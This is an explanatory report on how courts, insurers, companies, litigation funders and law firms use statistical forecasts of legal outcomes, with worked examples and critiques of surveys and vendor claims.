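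Suppose an employer offers 26,000 pesos now, and continuing the case gives an even chance of 70,000 pesos in two years. The expected payment is 35,000 pesos. A worker who discounts the future by 50% a year values that at about 15,600 pesos today and should take the offer. A lawyer who discounts by 10% a year values it at about 28,900 pesos and would rather wait. Each gets a fixed share of the money either way, so sharing it doesn't remove the disagreement.

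Differences in risk widen the gap between lawyers' interests and their clients'. The median lawyer in the survey had more than 30 cases open at once and could offset a loss in one with a win in another, while the worker had only one case and usually no job. The filing fee also gave lawyers a reason to take on weak claims and to inflate them. Private lawyers asked for 86% more than public lawyers in comparable cases but recovered no more, so their clients ended up with less after fees. However, the researchers adjusted for only five characteristics of each case, and workers with different kinds of claim may choose different lawyers.

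In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies, Seira says he hadn't expected this result and calls it one of his favourites. It is still an inference, because the researchers compared settlement rates and didn't observe what lawyers told their clients. They think it unlikely that the lawyers misunderstood so simple a sheet, but the lawyers may not have believed it. In the first phase, the lawyers were as overconfident as their clients, and a lawyer who honestly expects to win has little reason to show a client a discouraging average. The American lawyers reached their goals less often than they expected, which suggests that such honest overconfidence is common.

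The two explanations have different remedies. If lawyers hide forecasts out of self-interest, someone else has to give them to the client, but if lawyers distrust them, a forecast with a proven record might persuade them. In Mexico City, giving the forecast directly to the worker avoided both problems.

Mexico's 2019 labour reform followed the first approach. Most workers must now attend a conciliation meeting before suing, and a lawyer may accompany them but not represent them. Sadka helped draft the procedure and showed the legislative working group early results from the trials. Sadka and Molina report that new labour lawsuits in state courts fell from about 227,000 in 2018 to 95,000 in 2024. Settlements before a lawsuit also fell, from about 576,000 to 452,000, but their share of all disputes rose from 72% to 83% because lawsuits fell faster. These figures can't isolate the effect of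 forecasts, since the reform changed the whole procedure at once. In the podcast, Sadka still describes better forecasts as a future benefit of digital records.

### How far the results carry over

A forecast like this may be less likely to persuade workers to settle where courts work better. According to Sadka and Molina, employers in Mexico City never paid 53% of the judgments that workers won. A worker who refused to settle therefore often faced a long lawsuit followed by an unpaid judgment. If employers reliably paid, she would have more to gain from continuing, and an honest forecast might lead her to refuse an offer she would otherwise have accepted. The trial also covered only one city's labour court, where most cases are legally simple and depend on wages and length of service.

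The source of the forecast also matters. University researchers supplied it free of charge inside the court building. If an employer shows a dismissed worker a printout from a commercial product, she will probably be more suspicious, because she can't tell whether the employer ran several searches and kept the most favourable one. Gans's model of a forecast for sale assumes that this problem doesn't arise.

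Even the researchers' forecast was less neutral in the second phase than in the first. On the advice of the court's conciliators, the researchers gave the two sides different sheets. Both stated the expected settlement, but the worker's added how often workers collected nothing when a case went to judgment, and the employer's added how much workers received when they won. Each side saw the figure most likely to make it settle. The figures may all have been accurate, but the choice of figures served the court's wish to reduce its backlog.

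The forecast also reproduced the court's past failures. If workers recovered little because they couldn't prove wages paid in cash, the model predicted low recoveries for new workers in the same position. Sadka and colleagues defend this as accurate information about how the court works, and it is the right information for a worker deciding whether to accept an offer. They also note that if every dismissed worker received a forecast, more might sue, which would undo part of the reduction in the backlog.

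### Newer experiments

Woodruff and his colleagues are preparing an experiment at Mexico City's new conciliation centre, which sees workers before they sue. The centre has 90 conciliators and receives hundreds of people a day. The researchers plan to show the parties videos at the start of a meeting and to test ways of keeping them focused on reaching an agreement instead of on their anger. Statistical information is one of several kinds of help they are considering.

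Anthony Niblett, a law professor at the University of Toronto, is studying empirically how settlements change when the parties can see an algorithm's prediction as they negotiate. He described the study in a talk at the University of Hong Kong, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (Niblett, 2025). The talk's announcement gives no results, but it raises the possibility that judges will use such tools to help resolve civil disputes. A forecast would then mean something different to the parties, because the same kind of prediction might influence the judge. Niblett has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Blue J, a company that uses AI to help tax and legal professionals.

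*Online Dispute Resolution*, an online experiment registered in 2026, tests a platform that recommends terms. Two participants divide 100 points, and each has a private number of points to fall back on if they can't agree. Some bargain freely, while others use a structured procedure, in some cases with help from an algorithm. When the two requests are incompatible, the algorithm predicts both fallback amounts from the bids and recommends that each participant get their predicted amount plus half of what remains. If it predicts 30 points for one and 50 for the other, it recommends 40 and 60. If the predictions add up to more than 100, it recommends that they give up. This design can show whether people follow an algorithm's recommendation, but not whether they would trust one in a dispute over their own dismissal.

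For cases with too few precedents, Chao and two colleagues propose asking hundreds of people online to act as mock jurors. Each side summarizes its case in writing or in a video of about 15 minutes. In their example, 324 of 800 mock jurors (40.5%) find the defendant liable and award $1.42 million on average, so the claim is worth about $575,000. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well such verdicts match those of real juries. All three are principals of Hugo Analytics, a company that offers this kind of case evaluation.

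None of these projects tests the most common commercial use, in which a law firm or insurer buys a forecast and keeps it to itself. Published randomised trials of that use are hard to find, and experiments in law are rare. A review cited by Sadka and colleagues found only 50 in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015, most of them about mediation and other alternatives to trial. The closest evidence comes from the Mexico City hearings where only the lawyers received the forecast, which made almost no difference.

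An insurer might respond differently, because it pays the claim itself and has no client to inform. It could also run the experiment cheaply if it handles thousands of similar claims. It could show its staff the forecasts for a random half of the claims, then compare the two halves by how much it paid, how long the claims took and how much it spent on lawyers.

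## How insurers, companies and law firms use outcome statistics

Most buyers of outcome statistics need to decide how much money to set aside for a claim, offer the other side, or invest. That amount depends only partly on the chance of losing.

### From a probability to a reserve

Suppose a company's lawyer puts the chance that a court will find the company liable at 60%. If it does, the award will be €20,000 with a probability of 0.5, €40,000 with a probability of 0.35 or €80,000 with a probability of 0.15. The average award is therefore

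0.5 × 20,000 + 0.35 × 40,000 + 0.15 × 80,000 = €36,000

and 60% of that gives an expected cost of €21,600, before legal fees. The possible payments are:

| Result | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 40% | €0 |
| Low award | 30% | €20,000 |
| Middle award | 21% | €40,000 |
| High award | 9% | €80,000 |

The standard deviation of the payment is

√(0.30 × 20,000² + 0.21 × 40,000² + 0.09 × 80,000² − 21,600²) ≈ €23,800

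The typical error is thus larger than the reserve itself.

An insurer with 500 such claims expects to pay €10.8 million in total. If the claims are independent, so that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the others, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of claims. Here it is €23,800 × √500, or about €532,000, which is 5% of the expected total. A repeat player can therefore work with forecasts that are nearly useless to someone with a single case.

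Claims that depend on the same legal question are not independent. Suppose a higher court is about to rule on that question, and its ruling is equally likely to raise the chance of liability to 80% in every claim or lower it to 40%. Before the ruling, each claim still has a 60% chance of liability and an expected cost of €21,600, but the insurer will now pay a total of either about €14.4 million or about €7.2 million. The standard deviation of the total is €3.6 million, a third of the expected total, and it would still be a third if the insurer had 50,000 claims.

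An error in the forecast also affects every claim at once. If the true chance of liability is 70%, the insurer has set aside €1.8 million too little, which is more than three times the typical error from chance alone. A win rate taken from judgments can easily be off by ten percentage points because of the selection effect.

### Simulating a hundred judgments

*Comment le numérique transforme le droit et la justice* (Godefroy, Lebaron and Lévy-Vehel, 2019), a research note for the French justice system, describes a French method that directly produces the whole range of payments. Lévy-Vehel, who wrote the part on method, is a mathematician and the president of Case Law Analytics, a company that sells this kind of analysis.

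Modellers start with a narrow type of dispute, such as disputes over the payment that one spouse owes the other after a divorce to even out their living standards. Specialists in that field list the main facts and legal criteria that judges rely on, knowingly or not. The modellers code many past decisions by these criteria and train a program to decide as the judges did. For a new case, the program produces a set of simulated judgments. If 100 cases with the same criteria went to the Paris court of appeal, the 100 simulated results should match the court's 100 decisions as a group.

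For the claim above, the output would be 40 judgments for the company, 30 awards of €20,000, 21 of €40,000 and nine of €80,000. If the employee offers to settle for €25,000, the company's lawyer can see that, leaving legal fees aside, the company would have paid less than that in 70 of the 100 judgments and more in the other 30. A small company that could not survive an €80,000 award can see that it faces a 9% risk of one, which the average of €21,600 does not show.

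Lévy-Vehel prefers a distribution because he thinks there is no single answer to find. Two judges can decide the same case differently, and one judge can decide similar cases differently depending on the length of the hearing or the preceding case. No list of criteria describes a dispute completely, either. He also considers a single answer dangerous, because a computer's prediction of the decision would end up determining it. Godefroy, a law lecturer, adds that a judge or mediator can simply copy a single average into the case at hand, but has to interpret a distribution.

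The argument for showing a range is sound, but the claim that the simulated decisions match the real ones "exactly" is much too strong. Courts rarely decide 100 cases with identical criteria, so nobody can check most of these distributions directly, and the note includes no test results. The range also combines uncertainty from differences between judges, which the lawyer can't change, with uncertainty from facts that the criteria leave out, which she may know. If she has a signed warning letter that the criteria don't cover, the 100 judgments are too pessimistic for her client.

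### Company legal departments

A company has to decide whether the claim belongs in its published accounts. Under international rules, the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37) requires a company to record a provision (a type of reserve) if three conditions hold: a past event has created a present obligation, the company will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably.

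The parties to a lawsuit often dispute whether any obligation exists. IAS 37 then requires the company to weigh all the available evidence, including expert opinion, and decide whether an obligation is more likely than not. If so, the company records a provision. If not, it only mentions the claim in the notes to the accounts, or leaves it out if the chance of paying is remote. The standard doesn't require a statistical forecast, but a company could include one in its evidence.

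According to IAS Plus' *IAS 37*, a summary of the standard, companies measure a single lawsuit at the most likely amount, which often differs from the expected cost, and a large population of similar obligations at the expected value. The most likely award in the example is €20,000, but the full standard calls for a higher figure if the other possible outcomes are mostly higher, as they are here.

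American accounting rule ASC 450 requires companies to record a loss if it is "probable" and they can reasonably estimate it. Accountants generally read "probable" as well above 50%, although the rule gives no percentage. If every amount within a range is an equally good estimate, the company records the lowest. The table applies both rules to a single claim with the awards above.

| Chance of liability | Expected cost | IAS 37 | ASC 450 |
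|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | €16,200 | Note only | Note only |
| 60% | €21,600 | Provision of €20,000 or somewhat more | Probably a note only |
| 85% | €30,600 | Provision of €20,000 or somewhat more | Loss of €20,000 |

For a single claim, both rules use the probability mainly as a threshold. Under IAS 37, raising the probability from 60% to 85% adds €9,000 to the expected cost but little or nothing to the provision. Raising it from 49% to 51% can add the whole €20,000 to the provision. No tool described so far is accurate enough to tell 49% from 51%, so a finance director who wants to keep the claim out of the accounts can choose a convenient forecast. Insurers' obligations to their policyholders fall under another standard, IFRS 17, which uses probability-weighted averages.

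A company deciding whether to settle should start from the expected cost. If defending the claim to judgment would cost another €10,000, the company should be willing to settle for up to €31,600, or more if it dislikes risk, and this limit is the top of the settlement range.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright questioned over 400 senior in-house lawyers, most of them at American and Canadian organisations, for its *2025 Annual Litigation Trends Survey* (2025). Of these lawyers, 92% considered it important to settle before trial, and 56% said that doing so had become moderately or significantly more difficult in the past year. The chief legal officer of an insurance company complained of very high demands "with very little information up front". A database of earlier cases can't supply the missing information about a new case, but it can show whether the sum demanded is unusual.

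The organisations in the survey averaged 62 lawsuits each in 2024. A company with 62 independent claims like the one in the example would have a typical error of 14% in its total reserve, compared with 110% for one claim and 5% for 500. Real companies' lawsuits vary much more in size, and one very large case can outweigh the rest.

Legal departments can also use analytics to choose outside lawyers, by checking how often a firm has appeared in a certain court and with what results. It is unclear how many do. Norton Rose Fulbright asked what mattered most in hiring outside counsel but did not include past results among the possible answers. Cost and fee structure was chosen by 52% of respondents, industry knowledge and experience by 51%, and reputation by 36%.

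### Liability insurers and Colossus

Liability insurers, which pay claims against their policyholders, have used computers to value those claims for decades. The best-documented example is Colossus, a program that the American insurer Allstate introduced in 1995 and 1996 to value injury claims from car accidents. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces an agreement between Allstate and state regulators that describes how the program works.

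An insurance adjuster enters detailed medical information about the injury into Colossus. The program uses about 600 injury profiles and 10,000 rules to assign the injury severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which compensate for pain and other non-financial harm. The adjuster enters medical costs, lost wages and the injured person's share of the blame by hand. If the program values the pain at $20,000 and the adjuster enters $10,000 in bills and assigns the injured person 25% of the blame, the result is 75% of $30,000, or $22,500. An experienced colleague then consults the adjuster and sets Allstate's negotiating range.

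With Colossus, the adjuster decides fault and the dollar values come from settlements instead of judgments, so it doesn't forecast what a court will do. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate "tuned" the program by matching recent settlements to severity points in each of 119 regions.

Most injury claims end in a settlement, so settlement data cover many claims that judgments miss. But if an insurer bases its valuations on its own settlements, they can drift away from what courts would award. Suppose its adjusters always settle for 5% less than the program's figure, and the insurer repeatedly adjusts the program to match those settlements. After ten adjustments, the figures will have fallen by about 40%, apart from inflation, even if courts haven't changed their awards.

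Claimants and their lawyers accused Allstate of using the program to underpay. In 2009, insurance regulators led by Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began a joint examination. Examiners read more than a million pages of documents, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees, and received data on nearly two million injury claims. The regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". They found nothing improper in any particular round of tuning, but concluded that managers needed to supervise the tuning more closely.

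Allstate agreed to pay $10 million, and 45 states participated, according to Claims Journal (2010). The money went to the regulators, mainly to train examiners to monitor claims software, and none of it compensated claimants. Allstate also had to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and follow fixed rules for tuning the program. It could not require adjusters to settle at the program's value or reward them for settling above or below it. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing.

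A New York regulator, Steven Nachman, was more critical in CLM, a trade publication for claims managers. He said that regional managers had too much freedom to tune the program, and that some had left out important data, such as jury verdicts. The Consumer Federation of America's *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims* accuses the regulators of ignoring evidence that Allstate had deliberately cut payments. It quotes the program developer's sales literature, which promised to reduce the size of injury claims "by up to 20 percent".

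The sales promise shows what the developer thought insurers wanted to buy, but not how much Allstate paid. The regulators' finding doesn't settle the matter either, because they decided that reviewing individual claim files was unnecessary and so did not determine whether any particular payment was fair. Their data on Colossus claims started in 1995, when Allstate began using the program, so they could not compare payments before and after. They also found that Allstate had resolved over 90% of Colossus claims within its negotiating range, but adjusters had been told to negotiate within that range. A much better test would have been to have independent experts value a random sample of the files without seeing what Allstate had paid.

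CLM reported that nearly a quarter of the 100 largest American insurers used Colossus, and several others had competing programs. Newer tools come closer to predictive justice. *Intelligence artificielle et transformation des métiers de l'assurance de dommages* (Jacob, Souissi and Duplantis, 2023) describes systems that combine past decisions with the sums the parties asked for and offered to estimate an insurer's chance of winning in court and a range for the award. Other systems estimate how likely an injured worker is to sue. The paper reviews published work, much of it by consultants and vendors, and gives no figures on how many insurers use such tools.

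### Legal-expenses insurers and litigation funders

A legal-expenses insurer pays its policyholder's lawyers, usually when the policyholder wants to sue someone, so it needs to know whether the claim is worth bringing. British policies commonly cover a claim only if its chance of success is above 50%, so whether a policyholder gets a lawyer can depend on the forecast.

Several legal-expenses insurers in France use predictive tools to help settle disputes, according to Predictice's *Le service public de la justice face à la justice prédictive* (2020). Predictice, which sells such a tool, names no insurers and gives no results. In its invented example, someone owed €100,000 sues without a forecast and, after a year and a half, receives €70,000 and has €10,000 in legal costs. With a forecast of an 80% chance of winning, both sides see that they should settle for about €80,000.

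The comparison makes the product look better than it is, because it sets one disappointing lawsuit against an average. If the forecast is right, suing is worth €80,000 minus €10,000 in costs, or €70,000 on average. Settling therefore gains €10,000 and avoids a year and a half of waiting, and the two sides could have done that without software if they already agreed on the odds. The insurer's interest also differs from the policyholder's, because a settlement saves the insurer the €10,000 in fees whether the policyholder receives €80,000 or €50,000.

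Litigation funders use forecasts to estimate the return on investing in a case. Suppose a funder pays €1 million to bring a €10 million claim and receives 30% of the proceeds if it succeeds. At a 60% chance of winning, the funder gets back €1.8 million on average, and it breaks even at 33%. The length of the case matters about as much as the chance of winning. The average return is 34% a year if the money arrives after two years, but 12% if it takes five.

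Funders also choose among many claims, and the ones they pick can be those the tool has overrated. Suppose every claim on offer has a 50% chance of winning, but the tool's estimates vary between 40% and 60%. A funder that takes only the claims rated at 60% will still win half of them, and its average profit per claim will be €500,000 instead of the €800,000 it expected. The more claims a funder screens, the more of its choices will be overrated. Funders can correct for this by checking the win rate of the cases they financed, but they rarely publish those records, and independent figures on how many funders use commercial analytics are hard to find.

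### Law firms

Law firms use the statistics to advise clients, to decide where to sue and to win business. Nathaniel Haas, a Los Angeles lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* (2026), says his firm consults them throughout a case, from the first motion to dismiss to appeals. Lawyers can use them to reassure a client that a motion is worth the cost, though he warns that a judge's record on a handful of motions means little.

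Outcome statistics are well suited to choosing a court, because lawyers can act on the differences they find. If employees in similar cases win 60% of the time in one court and 50% in another, and the average award is €36,000 in both, filing in the first court is worth €3,600 more on average. A defendant can make the same calculation when deciding whether to move a case from an American state court to a federal one.

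Law firms use the data in pitches to show prospective clients how much experience they have with a court or an opponent. Pitching was the most common business use in a survey by LexisNexis (2026), which owns the analytics platform Lex Machina. A firm can choose the years, courts and types of case that make its record look best, so a client would do well to ask for the complete list of its cases.

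### How many use them

LexisNexis surveyed 207 people who work at American law firms. In firms with more than 50 lawyers, 86% said they had used legal analytics in their litigation practice, compared with 44% in smaller firms. These figures include many uses besides forecasting. LawNext's *Using Litigation Analytics Is Now 'Table Stakes,' Lex Machina Survey Finds* gives a breakdown from another edition of the survey, in which 79% used analytics to study judges, parties and opposing lawyers, 66% to assess cases, and 48% to predict outcomes.

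In the 2025 edition of its survey, Norton Rose Fulbright reported that 31% of companies used "AI or predictive analytics" to spot risk and 35% used them to address litigation. A company that only summarised documents with a chatbot could have answered yes. The next edition separated predictive analytics from other AI tools. Basu (2026), in *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*, reports that 64% used customised generative AI, while 28% used predictive analytics to prevent litigation, the lowest figure for any AI tool with that purpose. The 28% figure does not measure how many companies used predictive analytics to value lawsuits that had already begun.

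Two other surveys are easy to mistake for evidence about forecasting. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) covers AI at work in general. Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool* reports on a survey that asked AI and innovation leaders at law firms whether AI could accurately predict case results. It measured their opinions, and they are probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

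| Survey and sponsor | Sample | What respondents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, September 2024 | 400+ in-house lawyers, US and Canada | Using AI or predictive analytics to address litigation | 35% |
| Norton Rose Fulbright, September 2025 | 400+ in-house lawyers, US | Using predictive analytics to prevent litigation | 28% |
| LexisNexis, a vendor, 2026 | 207 people at US law firms | Having used legal analytics in litigation | 86% in larger firms, 44% in smaller |
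| Law.com Compass, a legal publisher's research service, early 2026 | AI leaders at 300 US law firms | Believing AI can accurately predict results | 62% yes, with limitations |
| Bloomberg Law, a publisher and vendor, 2026 | 700+ lawyers | Using AI at work | 83% |

The vendor's survey is the least trustworthy. LexisNexis doesn't explain how it found its 207 respondents, and people who know the product are more likely to answer a survey about it. Every respondent from a smaller firm agreed that analytics were valuable to their practice, but more than half of them hadn't reported using any, so the question seems to have measured goodwill towards the idea.

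Use of analytics has very probably grown, but the size of the increase is also doubtful. Lex Machina's Adam Masarek told the Daily Journal that 38% of respondents used analytics in their day-to-day work in 2018, and that the figure has generally been between 60% and 70% in recent years. But someone who tried a product once can say they have used it in their practice without using it every day.

None of the surveys can show whether anyone made better decisions. In its previous edition, LexisNexis (2025) reported that analytics had made case assessment faster and better, but this was the lawyers' view of their own work. Comparing reserves and settlement offers with what the claims finally cost would give better evidence, but it would require records of many claims. If a company had closed 62 claims like the one in the example and reserved €21,600 for each, the total cost could easily be 28%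 above or below the total reserve by chance alone. For an insurer with 500 such claims, the margin would be about 10%, provided that no single ruling had affected them all.

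## Who gains from better forecasts

An insurer can check its forecasts against hundreds of closed claims, while an injured person usually has one claim and nothing to compare it with. Some scholars conclude that better forecasts mostly help parties who already do well in court. Companies that sell forecasts argue that the least informed people stand to gain more than anyone else.

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter set out the basis of the first argument in 1974, when he contrasted repeat players with "one-shotters", who seldom go to court. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999), a retrospective on his work, gives the example of a manufacturer that expects lawsuits over a particular part, prepares a defence and improves it from one case to the next. Repeat players also get to know judges and clerks. They can also look beyond the result of a single case to the rules it may set,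 so they settle the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight the ones likely to produce a good one.

Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, expect software to unsettle the rules of procedure without replacing lawyers or judges. Engstrom and Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, expect some tools to help both sides, but they think the most powerful ones will favour repeat players for years because those tools need confidential records of past settlements.

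Haddad-Mimoun, who manages content at the French vendor Predictice, argues in *Predictice, un outil de datavisualisation au service de l'évaluation des dommages corporels* that a victim's lawyer who knows the average court award can negotiate with an insurer from a position of strength. She adds that insurers gain too, because victims who no longer fear being cheated are more willing to settle. She gives no figures on what either side received.

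Both of her claims can be true, but for different victims. Suppose an insurer is certainly liable and knows that courts award €50,000 on average for the injury. A trial would cost each side €5,000. The table assumes that the two sides agree on the midpoint of the settlement range.

| Award the victim expects | Her minimum | Insurer's maximum | Without the average | Once she knows the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
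| €30,000 | €25,000 | €55,000 | Settle at €40,000 | Settle at €50,000 |
| €50,000 | €45,000 | €55,000 | Settle at €50,000 | Settle at €50,000 |
| €80,000 | €75,000 | €55,000 | Trial: she keeps €45,000, insurer pays €55,000 | Settle at €50,000 |

With a better forecast, a victim who expected too little gains €10,000 at the insurer's expense. When a victim expected too much, each side gains €5,000 by avoiding a trial. The experiments with litigants suggest that overconfidence is common, but many of the dismissed workers in Mexico City didn't know what the law entitled them to, so both kinds of victim probably exist.

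All of this assumes that the victim sees the figure. If only the insurer has it, the victim who expects €30,000 will still settle for €40,000. Who gains from forecasts therefore depends largely on who can get the data.

### The price of court records

The US federal courts charge by the page for online access to their records. A lawyer can easily afford the file of one similar case, but calculating a win rate requires hundreds. Lera and colleagues obtained the records for their 102,721 cases through commercial providers.

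France publishes court decisions free of charge. According to the Ministère de la Justice (2022), the public release reached the administrative courts of appeal on 31 March 2022 and the civil, employment and commercial decisions of the ordinary courts of appeal on 15 April. FNUJA, a federation of young French lawyers, welcomed the release but noted that lawyers' access was still limited. Free decisions don't give a victim a forecast by themselves. In practice, she or her lawyer still has to pay a company to extract the awards from thousands of judgments and group the comparable ones.

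The price of the tool matters less to those who use it often. If a subscription costs €10,000 a year, an insurer with 500 claims pays €20 per claim, as does a law firm that represents 500 victims. A sole practitioner with ten such clients pays €1,000 per client. The difference in what users can afford is therefore partly between large and small law firms, not just between insurers and victims.

### Settlements that the public can't see

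Opening the courts' files would not reveal most of what insurers know. Engstrom and Engstrom report that about half of American injury claims in which the victim has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit. Many of the claims that do reach court end in a voluntary dismissal that includes no information about money. Engstrom and Engstrom also cite the legal scholar Stephen Yeazell, who observed that Americans can look up the price of a ten-year-old car but not the going rate for a broken leg and three weeks of lost work.

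An insurer knows the going rate for settling a claim because it has paid it thousands of times. Yeazell has proposed a public database that would list, for each settlement, the damages claimed, where the case was filed and the final sum. One of the Engstroms has suggested disclosure requirements for lawyers who take injury cases for a share of the proceeds. The Engstroms doubt that such reforms are feasible. They are equally doubtful about a forecasting tool run by the courts, because courts don't have the settlement data.

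Large injury firms do have some settlement data. A firm that has settled 5,000 car accident claims knows what insurers paid on each, even if its clients don't. Engstrom and Engstrom also acknowledge that a defendant with private information sometimes has a reason to share it, since showing a plaintiff that her claim is weak can save both sides a trial. The defendant has no such reason when the claim is stronger than the plaintiff thinks.

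### Insurers and large companies

Their main example of a repeat player's tool is what they call the "Walmart Suite", which Walmart developed with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation. It drafts routine court documents in employment disputes and customers' slip-and-fall claims. It also reportedly predicts how a case will end and what it will cost to fight, based on facts that include who the plaintiff's lawyer is.

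With such a tool, a company could settle quickly with plaintiffs who have strong claims and good lawyers, and take the others to judgment. Engstrom and Engstrom call this the "litigation of losers". It could also lower later awards, because judges in many American states check whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with earlier awards for similar injuries. Suppose courts would award $100,000 for an injury in a well-prepared case and $60,000 in a badly prepared one. If the company settles all the well-prepared cases, the published awards cluster around $60,000. A judge may then consider $100,000 excessive for the next well-prepared plaintiff who goes to trial.

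The mechanism makes sense, and Galanter described it long before the software existed, but it is harder to show that it has happened. Engstrom and Engstrom report that plaintiffs won 70% of the federal civil cases that reached judgment in 1985, but around 40% or less in recent decades. The median jury award in state courts also fell, from $72,000 in 1992 to $43,000 in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. But they list many other possible causes, including more lawsuits by prisoners, stricter rules for plaintiffs and less sympathetic jurors. Selection makes win rates an unreliable measure of the quality of claims or the fairness of courts, and the reported fall in awards ends in 2005, when few companies had forecasting software. LegalMation's own figures are for drafting time, which it says fell from between six and eight hours per case to less than one.

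There is more direct evidence on Colossus, the software that insurers use to value injury claims. A review by the consultancy McKinsey found that it had reduced Allstate's payments by around 20% on the claims it evaluated. Engstrom and Engstrom think it likely that some of the reduction came from paying less on fraudulent or inflated claims. But even if the offers were too low, claimants' lawyers could do little to resist them. The median jury award in a car accident case was about $17,000 in 2005, and a lawyer who takes a third of that earns about $5,500, which rarely justifies a trial.

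Insurers have well-established advantages in data and in their ability to spread errors over many claims. At least one insurer also paid less after adopting valuation software. It is not known whether large companies have moved the law in their favour by forecasting which cases to fight, and an outsider would need their settlement records to find out.

### People sued without a lawyer

Companies often sue individuals, though most discussions of forecasting imagine the reverse. Lera and colleagues note that low-value, routine claims dominate American state courts, and that companies that file many suits often bring these claims against people without lawyers. Engstrom and Engstrom cite figures from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation, showing that debt collection suits rose from fewer than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and from one in nine civil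 cases to one in four.

A debt collector hardly needs to forecast the judgment, because it usually wins when the debtor doesn't respond, but it does need to know who will pay. Suppose it costs $200 to sue over a $1,000 debt, and 15% of debtors pay in full after a judgment while the rest pay nothing. Suing everyone loses $50 per case on average. If software can sort 10,000 debtors into two equal groups, one in which 25% will pay and one in which 5% will, suing only the first group makes a profit of $250,000. Forecasting would then lead to 5,000 lawsuits that would otherwise not be worth bringing.

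The debtor needs a different forecast, and a simple win rate could mislead her badly. Suppose that out of 1,000 debtors, 900 never respond and lose, while 40 of the 100 who do respond defeat the claim. The overall win rate is 4%, which makes a defence look hopeless, but debtors who respond win 40% of their cases. Even 40% may be too high for her, because people with good defences are probably more likely to respond. A useful tool would have to separate debtors who respond from those who don't, and tell her how to respond and by when.

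Debt collectors could plausibly gain a great deal from forecasts, because they have thousands of similar cases and know whether each debtor paid. Studies that measure this gain are hard to find, and so are studies that test giving forecasts to debtors. People who ignore a court summons also seem unlikely to look for statistics about it.

### Plaintiffs' firms in 2026

In 2026 the American insurance press began to say that the injured person's side had the better technology. In *Is insurance defense falling behind in litigation's AI arms race?* (Snape, 2026), Ashley Fetyko, a lawyer who defends insurers' cases, says that plaintiffs' firms use AI to find clients and to pick out the claims most likely to produce a "nuclear" verdict, the industry's term for a very large jury award, usually above $10 million. A claims manager at Sedgwick, which handles claims for insurers and companies, says much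 the same.

Rabb (2026, *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*) adds that firms search data for favourable courts and sympathetic jurors and hire online mock juries of up to 1,200 people. A defence lawyer in Massachusetts told Rabb about a trial in which lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a national injury firm, had details of each potential juror's social media posts, property and employment within an hour of receiving the list. He had much less information and didn't know what software they were using.

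Only some of what insurers tend to describe as one trend is outcome forecasting. Choosing which claims to take on requires forecasting what each is worth, and choosing a court requires comparing courts' past results. Researching jurors instead helps a lawyer influence who will decide the case, and a forecast made from past verdicts is of little use for predicting what a jury will do when one side has helped to select it.

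Lawyers can use mock juries to estimate an award, and also to try out arguments and keep the one that produces the highest figure. Choosing an argument this way makes the estimate less reliable. If lawyers test ten equally good versions of an argument, and chance typically moves each version's average award by $1 million, the best-looking version will appear about $1.5 million better than it is. Lawyers can correct for this by testing that version again on new mock jurors.

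*JuryBall*, a $200 book by three trial lawyers, recommends large mock juries and says that lawyers will soon need big data in every case worth more than $500,000. Mock jurors cost less than $60 each for about an hour, so a panel of 1,200 would cost less than $72,000. That could be up to 43% of the fee for a lawyer who takes a third of a $500,000 award. A panel of 300 would cost less than $18,000.

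The book's best example supports the idea that forecasts help victims refuse low offers. The defendant in a child sexual abuse case in New Mexico offered $15 million. Mock juries suggested that even a bad day at trial would bring at least $77 million, so the plaintiff's lawyers refused, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The verdict confirmed that the offer was low. But the $77 million was meant as a lower limit, so a verdict more than six times higher can't show whether the method estimates awards accurately. The authors also chose the example to promote their method, and a reader can't tell how often lawyers rejected a good offer on the same kind of evidence and lost.

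Insurers complain that these techniques are driving up awards and settlements. Their figures do show large increases, and *Nuclear Verdicts Go Boom, Increase 40.7% in 2025* (Hemenway, 2026) cites a report from a strategic communications firm. But the figures don't establish the cause, and some of the losses that insurers mention began long before the current tools. *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 2024 was the 14th year in a row in which American insurers lost money on commercial vehicle cover. Some insurance executives blame their own side. *Nuclear verdict threat fueled by insurance industry inertia, panel warns* (Snape, 2026) describes a panel that attributed rising costs to outdated defence tactics.

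Nearly all these accounts come from insurers, claims managers and their lawyers, who have an interest in portraying plaintiffs' firms as dangerous. Morgan & Morgan's lawyers and press office could not be reached for comment. Some plaintiffs' firms probably do use data in these ways, since *JuryBall* openly recommends it. The effect on awards is unproven. Even if an increase were proven, it would still be unclear whether juries had become too generous or earlier victims had settled for too little.

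PYMNTS suggests that victims also benefit because cheaper preparation makes smaller claims worth bringing. Suppose a firm takes a third of the award and has a 60% chance of winning. It earns a fifth of the award on average, so if preparation costs $10,000, it should turn down claims below $50,000. If software reduces the cost to $4,000, the limit falls to $20,000. This would help people whom lawyers now turn away, though most of the saving in this example comes from drafting and research, not forecasting.

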